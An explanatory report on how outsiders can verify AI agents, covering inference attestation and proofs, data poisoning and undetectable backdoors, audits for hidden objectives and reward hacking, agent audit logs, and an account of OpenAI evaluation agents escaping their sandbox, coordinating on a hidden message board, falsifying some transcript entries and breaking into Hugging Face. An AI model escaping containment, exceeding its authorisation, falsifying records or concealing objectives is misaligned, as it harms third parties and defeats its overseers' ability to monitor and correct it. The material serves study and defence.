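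Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers published three (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) in which someone with access to a server attaches a device to the connection between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked on machines with current DDR5 memory. In some cases, TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report falsely stating that software ran in a protected environment. TEE.fail showed that this could also defeat attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

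Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That position is reasonable if the customer is worried about remote intruders, but less reassuring if the customer distrusts the operator, who may own the machine.

If the procurement service rents its servers from a large cloud company, the service's staff can't attach anything to them, so attestation is still good evidence even if the service is dishonest. But the manager's company needs to confirm that the report came from the cloud company's hardware, since a stolen key can sign reports from anywhere. If the servers are in the service's own office, attestation deserves much less weight.

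### Running the model again

A checker who has a copy of the model does not need special hardware. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the model's internal values while the model generates an answer. The checker later feeds the same prompt and answer into her copy and compares the values. Checking is much faster than generating the answer because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass.

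The values won't match exactly, even if the provider is honest. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits would get:

```
(1,000 + 4) + 4  =  1,000 + 4  =  1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4)  =  1,000 + 8  =  1,010
```

Different GPUs and software add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies accumulate over a long answer, so an ordinary hash of the values would not match. TOPLOC relies on the largest values, which rounding disturbs least. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte record. The checker computes her own values and counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, an answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ. TOPLOC also compares the finer digits where the exponents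 agree.

| What differed between the provider and the checker | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software | 28 at most |
| A hidden prompt to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| A hidden prompt to avoid homelessness and poverty | 74 at least |
| A hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 at least |
| The model | 125 at least |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. They expect light retraining and slight prompt changes to be much harder to detect. A line telling the agent to prefer Harbour when prices are close might well go undetected.

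TOPLOC also fails to detect a provider that writes the answer with a cheaper model and then runs the promised model over it to produce the right values. *DiFR* (2025) checks how each token was chosen, which TOPLOC does not. The provider and checker use the same random seed, which leaves an honest provider little freedom in its choices, and the checker compares the provider's tokens with those her own copy of the model predicts. Within 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one; the error rate depends on where the checker sets the threshold. A second version, which compares compressed internal values, needed only two tokens.

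Checking every answer is unnecessary if the provider can't predict which ones the checker will choose. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on computers belonging to strangers, with TOPLOC checking their work. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and contributors lost rewards for failing them. If a provider alters a share *f* of its answers and the checker tests *n* at random, the chance of testing at least one altered answer is

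1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of answers were altered, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling is much worse at finding a single altered chair order among 100,000. A checker who tests 1% of the answers has only a 1% chance of picking that one. In a dispute, however, the company can ask for a rerun of that order, provided the service kept the complete prompt and the saved values.

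The checker also needs the model's weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer or an auditor the developer trusts can check a closed one.

### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone check a model's calculation without rerunning it or holding its weights. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives the basic idea. Suppose a server claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

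A × (B × r) = C × r

Using a random check to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and a public commitment fixes the weights beforehand. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns only that the claim is true, so the developer can keep the weights secret.

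Costs have fallen quickly. The following times come from different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough comparison.

| Proof system | Model | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the DeepProve time from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Ong and colleagues report that checking a zkLLM proof takes 803 seconds, compared with 81 milliseconds for TOPLOC. They seem to have confused this with the time needed to create the proof, because checking took 2.36 seconds in the newer measurement, which used a somewhat smaller model.

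*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the price of the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is small compared with a $2,000 order. Creating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It covers every token of the reply, including random choices made from a seed the server doesn't control, so the server's operator can't keep generating replies until one suits them. The file is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

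Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle the large files.

The proof also requires exact arithmetic, so the operator must run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A valid proof shows that the whole-number version ran, which may matter to a customer who was promised the original.

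Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg, a competitor, reports that it has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. Each proof is about 19 MB. By default, though, it checks only one token of output, and it doesn't check random sampling. An operator could also cut a reply short, and the shortened reply would still pass.

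Other designs reduce the work by dividing it or checking less of it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, with proofs of under 4 KB for each half of a layer. The attention half, which relates the tokens to one another, takes longer as the model gets larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to all the model's internal values in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. This spot check gives much weaker assurance than a proof of the whole calculation, and it exposes some of the weights.

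Any of these proofs would be valid even if the prompt favoured Harbour, as long as the model received that prompt. The manager's company would discover the extra line only if it could read the prompt or compare its hash with that of an approved version.

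## Checking whether training has changed a model's objectives

A preference for Harbour Office Supply could also be in the model's weights, where the manager's company couldn't find it by reading the instructions. Suppose the developer retrained the model, and the new version tends to pick Harbour when prices are close. The developer signs the new file, the procurement service loads it, and attestation confirms that the approved model is running. Every hash matches because the developer computed the reference hash after the retraining.

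A matching hash proves that two files contain the same bytes. Hashing does not measure what those bytes make a model do, so a mismatch is a poor guide to behaviour.

| Change to the weights | Hash | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | The same, including any unwanted preference |
| The service rounds each weight slightly | Completely different | Almost the same |
| The developer retrains the model on purchases from Harbour | Completely different | May favour Harbour |

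### Written, rewarded and learned objectives

The developer might write that the agent should choose the cheapest chair that meets the request. Training can't reward that sentence directly, so people or software grade sample purchases. Suppose the graders tend to give higher marks to purchases with detailed justifications. Harbour has the longest product descriptions, which make such justifications easy to write, so the model may learn to choose Harbour even though nobody intended it.

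A similar problem arises in programming when a developer wants working code but rewards code that passes certain tests. A model can earn the reward by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers.

An investigator can find the written objective in a document and the rewarded objective in the training data and grading software. The investigator has to infer the learned objective from the model's behaviour, and tests reveal it only in the situations somebody thought to try.

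### Published specifications and their versions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known written objectives. Both companies have put them in the public domain (OpenAI with the spec's second version, and Anthropic in *Claude's Constitution* (2026)), so anyone may keep copies and check for unannounced edits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also give dates for recent updates to the spec:

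| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Placed "root" rules above system-level ones and added principles for agents |
| 27 October 2025 | Clarified that some tool results may carry implicit authority, and expanded the guidance on mental health |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Revised the guidance on teenagers and false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits |

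The October change could matter in a dispute over the chairs. It covers tool results, such as a supplier's notice that every order needs a delivery code, if they are relevant, fit the user's intent and avoid unintended side effects. An investigator should therefore read the version that applied on the day of the order.

It is harder to tell which version a model learned from, because the entries for these updates don't name the models OpenAI trained on them. GPT-5.6 Sol began reaching ChatGPT users nearly six weeks before the August update, so the August text may not describe what OpenAI trained it to do.

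Scores for how well a model follows its specification need similar care, because a company could raise them just by rewriting a rule to match what its models already do. When OpenAI published the second version of its spec, it reported that its models followed the spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment, but said policy changes might explain some of it. A fair comparison tests the old and new models against the same text. OpenAI has released its test prompts, which helps outsiders make that comparison.

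Anthropic published its original constitution in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026. The company had found that Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains in general terms how the text enters training. Claude uses it to write practice conversations and model answers and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. A clause might therefore affect the weights by this route:

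clause → practice conversation → ranking of answers → change to the weights

A reader can see the clause and knows that the other steps exist, but can't find the conversations that a particular clause produced or tell how much they changed the model. The developer could label each conversation with the clause and version that produced it. If the model later favoured Harbour, an auditor would then know which conversations to examine.

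In late 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. This was unusually direct evidence of what a model had been trained on, but a model that can recite a rule doesn't necessarily follow it. Anthropic also published its new constitution after Opus 4.5 came out, so the published wording may differ from what that model learned.

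### A few hundred documents

A small addition to the training data can change what a model does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports experiments by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing malicious documents. The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The number of malicious documents needed stayed roughly constant, even though the largest model was trained on more than 40 times as much text as the smallest. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts that number at about 250.

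Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The new result casts doubt on this assumption but doesn't establish what happens in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

If 250 such documents are hidden among 100 million, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them, and she might not recognise one if she did. A complete record of the data is more useful once she has a lead. If she learns that a website hosted malicious pages, she can look up their hashes in the record to check whether the model was trained on them.

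### Linking the data to the weights

The simplest record of training is a signed list of hashes, one for each data file and each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). Such a list doesn't prove that the listed data produced the weights, because a dishonest developer could sign a clean dataset and train on another.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of their tests relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts text unusually well just after being trained on it. If the developer claims that the model was trained on Harbour's catalogue on the third day, checkpoints from around then should predict the catalogue unusually well. Choi and colleagues also have the developer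 commit to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that the developer can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

A model can pass the overfitting test even if it was also trained on documents that the developer left off the list. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol also doesn't work when the data are not fully known before training. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist beforehand, because the model is rewarded for answers it produces during training. The protocol therefore can't cover the stage in which biased graders might teach the model to prefer Harbour.

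A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into short segments, saves the state at the start of each and the weights at the end, and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks segments using a number that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. She reruns those segments and measures how far her weights are from the recorded ones. Because different machines round differently, she has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest trainer might hide a small change among them.

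Gensyn, a company that develops tools for this kind of training, removed the discrepancies between machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training run others can reproduce bit for bit, even on different types of processor. The software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, calculates each random number from the seed and its position, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines take part. An auditor can replay one training step on an ordinary computer, and many auditors together could cover the whole run. Fixing the order of addition makes the calculations slower.

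The final hash alone doesn't prove how Donaghy and colleagues trained the model, although they say it "definitively proves" this. Somebody also has to replay the steps, and an unchecked step could contain undeclared data.

Instead of saving every checkpoint, the trainer can record a compact summary of each update. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, multiply each table of weights, W, by a fixed and much narrower table, Q, and hash the result:

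summary = H( W × Q )

A later change D to the weights leaves the summary the same only if D × Q = 0, and Liu and Sharma prove that such a change can't be limited to a few weights. The software also records a hash of the data used in each update and replays a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests. With the software, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

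Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model, but they spread the changes evenly over the run. If an attacker put 250 documents into 250 different updates, the chance of replaying at least one of those updates would be

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If all 250 went into a single update, the chance would be only 1%. A model might not learn the backdoor from one update, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify this program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer can study it for as long as they like.

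Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every update instead of a sample, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their own model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), fine-tuning is the natural place to start because the developer can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible and proofs to establish which batches the trainer used. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs show the developer followed a public training method, but many developers treat their methods as trade secrets.

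A perfect training record would not solve the Harbour problem if the declared data included Harbour's marketing or the declared grading method rewarded long justifications. The proof would be valid, but the recorded training would itself have taught the model the preference.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors can also study the finished model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, tested whether this works. They gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, so that it sought high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams with varying access investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a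 model's internal numerical values into features that people can often interpret, recovered it.

A test with one model and four teams can't establish how often audits succeed, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring one country's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

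An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigating agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that got the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
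| Chat, plus a helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse because they produced false leads. The honesty tool, for example, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they raised detection of one model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. The helper that wrote texts for the model to continue found it in 15 of 16.

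Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The researchers had trained the hardest group on example conversations and explicitly penalised those models for confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for this group. A more capable investigator might do better, but a preference that arises by accident over a long training run could be harder to find than these planted ones.

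*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on a problem close to the Harbour case. The researchers trained two models to promote an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse, and to pursue two other odd objectives. They removed the internal patterns that a reference set of other models could explain and searched the rest. The features they found clearly reflected the planted objectives, and one responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". On average, these features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active in transcripts showing the behaviour as in ordinary ones. But the search compared those two kinds of transcript, so the auditor already needed examples of the behaviour. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a suspicious pattern than to finding an unnoticed one.

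Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model rarely exposed a planted loyalty, and only when the auditors knew whom it favoured. Reviewing the training data, however, identified poisoned examples. A company that can choose only one form of access may therefore learn more from the training data than from unlimited conversation with the model.

### The theoretical limit on finding backdoors

A failed audit might mean that the auditors used poor tools. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors would defeat any practical tool. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key with which it can slightly alter any application, x, to produce a new one, x′, that gets the opposite decision:

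decision(x′) = −decision(x)

Here +1 means approval and −1 refusal. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount.

One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered model reverses its decision if the input contains a valid hidden signature. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find an application that the original and altered models classify differently. The guarantee therefore depends on signatures being practically impossible to forge, and it doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the weights.

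Another way to plant a backdoor is for the company to follow the agreed training method on the agreed data but choose the initial random numbers dishonestly. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and not for large language models.

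The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that favours Harbour in ordinary purchases. An undetectable backdoor must almost never change the model's output on normal inputs, so comparing enough orders would reveal a general preference. The theorem would apply to a model that chose Harbour only when a product code contained a secret signature.

The theorem also does not rule out prevention. A verifier can check the whole training process if she supplies the random numbers or has proof that the trainer generated them honestly. OPEN-1B calculates its random numbers from a seed by a public formula, which leaves a dishonest trainer much less freedom than choosing each number directly. If an outsider chose the seed, the trainer could not influence the numbers.

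The bank could instead add random noise to each application before the model reads it. This can disrupt the small change that triggers the backdoor, but the bank needs to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who anticipates the noise can also use a larger change. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

Outsiders who can only poison the training data have less power than the trainer. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider's backdoor can't be as well protected as a trainer's if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the training process must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker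 can't install it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that don't. If the developer kept the training data, the poisoned documents may supply them. An auditor who has only the weights must first find inputs that trigger it.

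## How an outside audit is carried out

To settle most disputes about an agent's purchases, an auditor has to establish what the manager asked for, what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it. She can do this without searching the model's weights, but most of the records she needs belong to the procurement service, whose conduct she is examining.

### Who holds the records

In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposes that the operator sign a record of each important action and that a separate "evidence custodian" store it. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. If one company does both jobs, Emirdag considers the protection against tampering void. The profile is an individual draft from April that expires on 15 October 2026. Like Toraman's profile, it adapts the SCITT standard to agents, but it puts more weight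 on who stores the log.

An audit of the chair order could involve five parties:

- The operator, here the procurement service, signs a record of each purchase.
- The custodian checks each record on arrival, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt.
- The witness keeps the log's size and latest hash, in case the custodian rewrites it.
- The auditor compares the log with the manager's instructions and with other people's records.
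- The relying party acts on the auditor's report. It might be an insurer deciding whether to pay for unwanted chairs.

Emirdag's draft groups the auditor with the relying parties and includes no witness. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian who colluded could invent or suppress records. A witness would stop them from rewriting old records unnoticed, but they could still agree on a false record at the start. If the procurement service hires and pays the custodian, the custodian also has a reason to please it.

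The operator must record every "material action", meaning one that moves money, makes or changes a contract, uses regulated data, significantly affects someone's rights, or commits an outside system to something hard to undo. Placing the chair order would count, but searching a catalogue probably wouldn't. This keeps the log short, but the auditor has to look elsewhere for the supplier's page that misled the agent.

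A valid record can also contain very little information. At the lowest of three identity levels, it needs to identify only the agent and the operator, and the manager's name and any evidence of what she wanted are optional. The company should insist on the highest level, which requires at least one credential from the chain of authority between the principal and the agent, and should also make the manager's name compulsory.

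### Auditing the chair order

Suppose the manager ordered up to ten chairs on Monday 5 October and cut the number to six an hour later. Too many chairs arrived, so her company hired an auditor.

1. *Fix the period.* The auditor chooses 5 to 16 October, which leaves time for late deliveries and refunds to appear. She also has to decide which agents to cover. Under Emirdag's profile each agent has its own chain, so the service could buy chairs through a second agent and present a perfect log for the first. She asks the custodian for every chain that the service's keys have signed.
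2. *Get the latest hash from the witness.* She does this before asking the service for anything. The witness reports 212 records, so a log with 211 is missing one.
3. *Check signatures and inclusion.* For each record, software confirms that the contents match their hash, that the signature is valid, that the sequence number is one higher than the last, and that the chain hash is correct:

chain hash(n) = H( content hash(n) + chain hash(n−1) + time of action + agent's identifier )

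4. *Match each action to an authority.* She looks for the request behind each purchase, confirms that the person could make it, and checks whether anyone changed or withdrew it before the agent acted.
5. *Compare the log with the supplier's records.* She gets invoices and delivery notes directly from Harbour Office Supply and compares them with the company's card statement.
6. *Report the exceptions.* Here she finds three purchases with problems.

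| Purchase | In the log? | Authority | Harbour's records | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chairs on Tuesday, $1,950 | Yes | Order for up to 10, cut to 6; finance director approved the total five minutes after the purchase | Invoice and delivery for 10 | Four chairs too many, and late approval |
| 4 chairs on Thursday, $780 | No | None found | Invoice and delivery for 4 | Unlogged and unauthorised |
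| 2 footrests on Friday, $90 | Yes | Separate order from the manager | Nothing | No sign that the purchase happened |

Software can do the second and third steps almost unaided. The others need judgement.

| Step | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|
| Fix the period | Which dates, agents and accounts could matter |
| Get the latest hash | Whether the witness is independent |
| Check signatures and inclusion | Nothing, unless a check fails |
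| Match actions to authority | Whether the manager's words cover this purchase, and whether late approval counts |
| Compare with the supplier | Which record to believe when two disagree |
| Report exceptions | Which ones matter, and how certain she is |

The cryptographic checks found none of the three exceptions. Thursday's purchase never got a sequence number, so the log has no gap where its record should be. Emirdag argues that such a gap would reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controlled the recording software, but this works only if the attacker removes the record after it has been numbered.

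The auditor should also compare the time the service gives for each action with the custodian's own timestamp. The custodian checks only that the action time is no later than the recording time, and that the record arrives less than five minutes after it was made. The service could therefore record Tuesday's purchase on Friday and pass both checks, but the comparison would show the delay.

She also can't assume that the agent ignored the manager's correction, because the correction may never have reached it. Each record contains a hash of the agent's input. If the service still has the input text, she can verify it against the hash and check whether it contains "six". If the service has deleted the text, she has to report that she can't tell whether the agent received the correction.

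A company can rehearse an audit before any dispute arises. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one consequential action an AI agent took in the previous week and using only existing records to explain it. The records should show which agent acted, what it was allowed to do, why the software permitted the action, what the agent had read, and the order of events.

### Who pays the auditor

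If the procurement service pays the auditor, she may lose the next contract by writing a damaging report. Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. The manager's company could pay instead, but one audit for all the service's customers is much cheaper than a separate audit for each, so operators will often pay. The customers can reduce the pressure by choosing the auditor themselves, giving her a contract that the service can't end early, and letting her report exceptions without the service's approval.

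Insurance is another possible source of independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with certification under AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes wants to know how likely they are, though it also wants to sell policies. Such a certificate covers an operator's general controls and is weak evidence about any one purchase. Before relying on one, a customer should find out whether the auditor saw records from outside the operator's systems.

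An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to get OpenAI's approval for its account, and OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

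Emirdag gives each record a retention label, with standard periods from one to seven years, but the labels are only informational. The custodian's log never loses a record, but the service and the model's provider hold the full prompts and catalogue pages. How long the provider keeps them depends on the product and the contract. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days and the manager disputes the order on day 45, the service's copy is the only one left. Before the first purchase, the company should agree on retention periods and a rule that any dispute suspends deletion.

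Full records may contain home addresses, card numbers and unrelated conversations. Emirdag proposes that the operator remove sensitive fields before signing the records and leave a hash of each original value. Someone entitled to see the original can then check it against the hash.

The draft doesn't require a random value in the hash, so short values are easy to guess. In a 16-digit card number, for example, the first six digits identify the bank, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Someone who knows the bank has only nine digits to guess, or a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes.

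Deletion is harder still, because Emirdag defines no way for people to see or erase data about themselves and leaves this to the custodian, which must never delete a record. The custodian could hold only headers and hashes, while the service held the contents and could erase them on request. Auditors could then still check the chain hash and sequence number, which need only the header, but nobody could verify the signature, which also covers the contents. Emirdag's claim that verification doesn't require the contents is therefore only partly true. Signing only the header, which already contains a hash of the contents, would keep the signature verifiable after the contents were erased.

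A competitor who obtained only the headers could see which agent acted and when, and could estimate from that how often the company buys furniture.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the culprit

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 tested many of these ideas. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it reported more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them.

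OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that stopping it isn't necessary |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal server |
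| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affects its data |
| 19 July | Another alert sounds at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The two companies had to work together to attribute the attack, which they did seven days after it ended and about a day after the last alert. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The chair auditor's comparison with Harbour's invoices works in the same way.

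OpenAI had relevant evidence more than three weeks earlier. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood how important the agents' messages were. A better log would not have solved this, because staff had already traced the June activity to the right evaluation.

### Which records survived

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It reconstructed them by matching its own logs with logs from an outside system the agents had used. The recovery was partly luck, because the agents had left the outside logs behind. Hugging Face decoded most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted commands.

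Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An auditor who expects to read such material should have a suitable model ready.

OpenAI's part of the record was larger and had more gaps. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board.

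To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The chair auditor could test the log the same way, by choosing invoices at random and looking for each purchase in it.

The investigators found other weaknesses:

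- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages from the live system. It reports keeping the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then agents had held administrator access to the server for at least a day, so the investigators couldn't exclude later edits.
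- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small in scale.

OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for the server, so a login record couldn't show which agent had acted. OpenAI both ran the agents and kept the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it had cut anything from the transcripts, but they had no hash held by an outside party to check them against.

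### Did anyone authorise the attack?

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the agents as having gone rogue. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), he argues that the system "followed specific instructions" in its prompt and that people chose to switch off its safeguards. OpenAI could have settled the first point by including the prompt in its report, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report doesn't include it.

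Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness in its target. They also quote an agent reasoning that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the attack went beyond the agents' instructions, although outsiders still can't check the exact wording. Cools's account of the safeguards is better supported, because OpenAI agrees it disabled them for the test.

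Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons, according to an AI classifier. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so some may have treated these assignments as legitimate orders. If the agents had used signed delegation, an auditor could have identified which orders traced back to a person.

### The investigators' terms

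Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They interviewed nine of its researchers but couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

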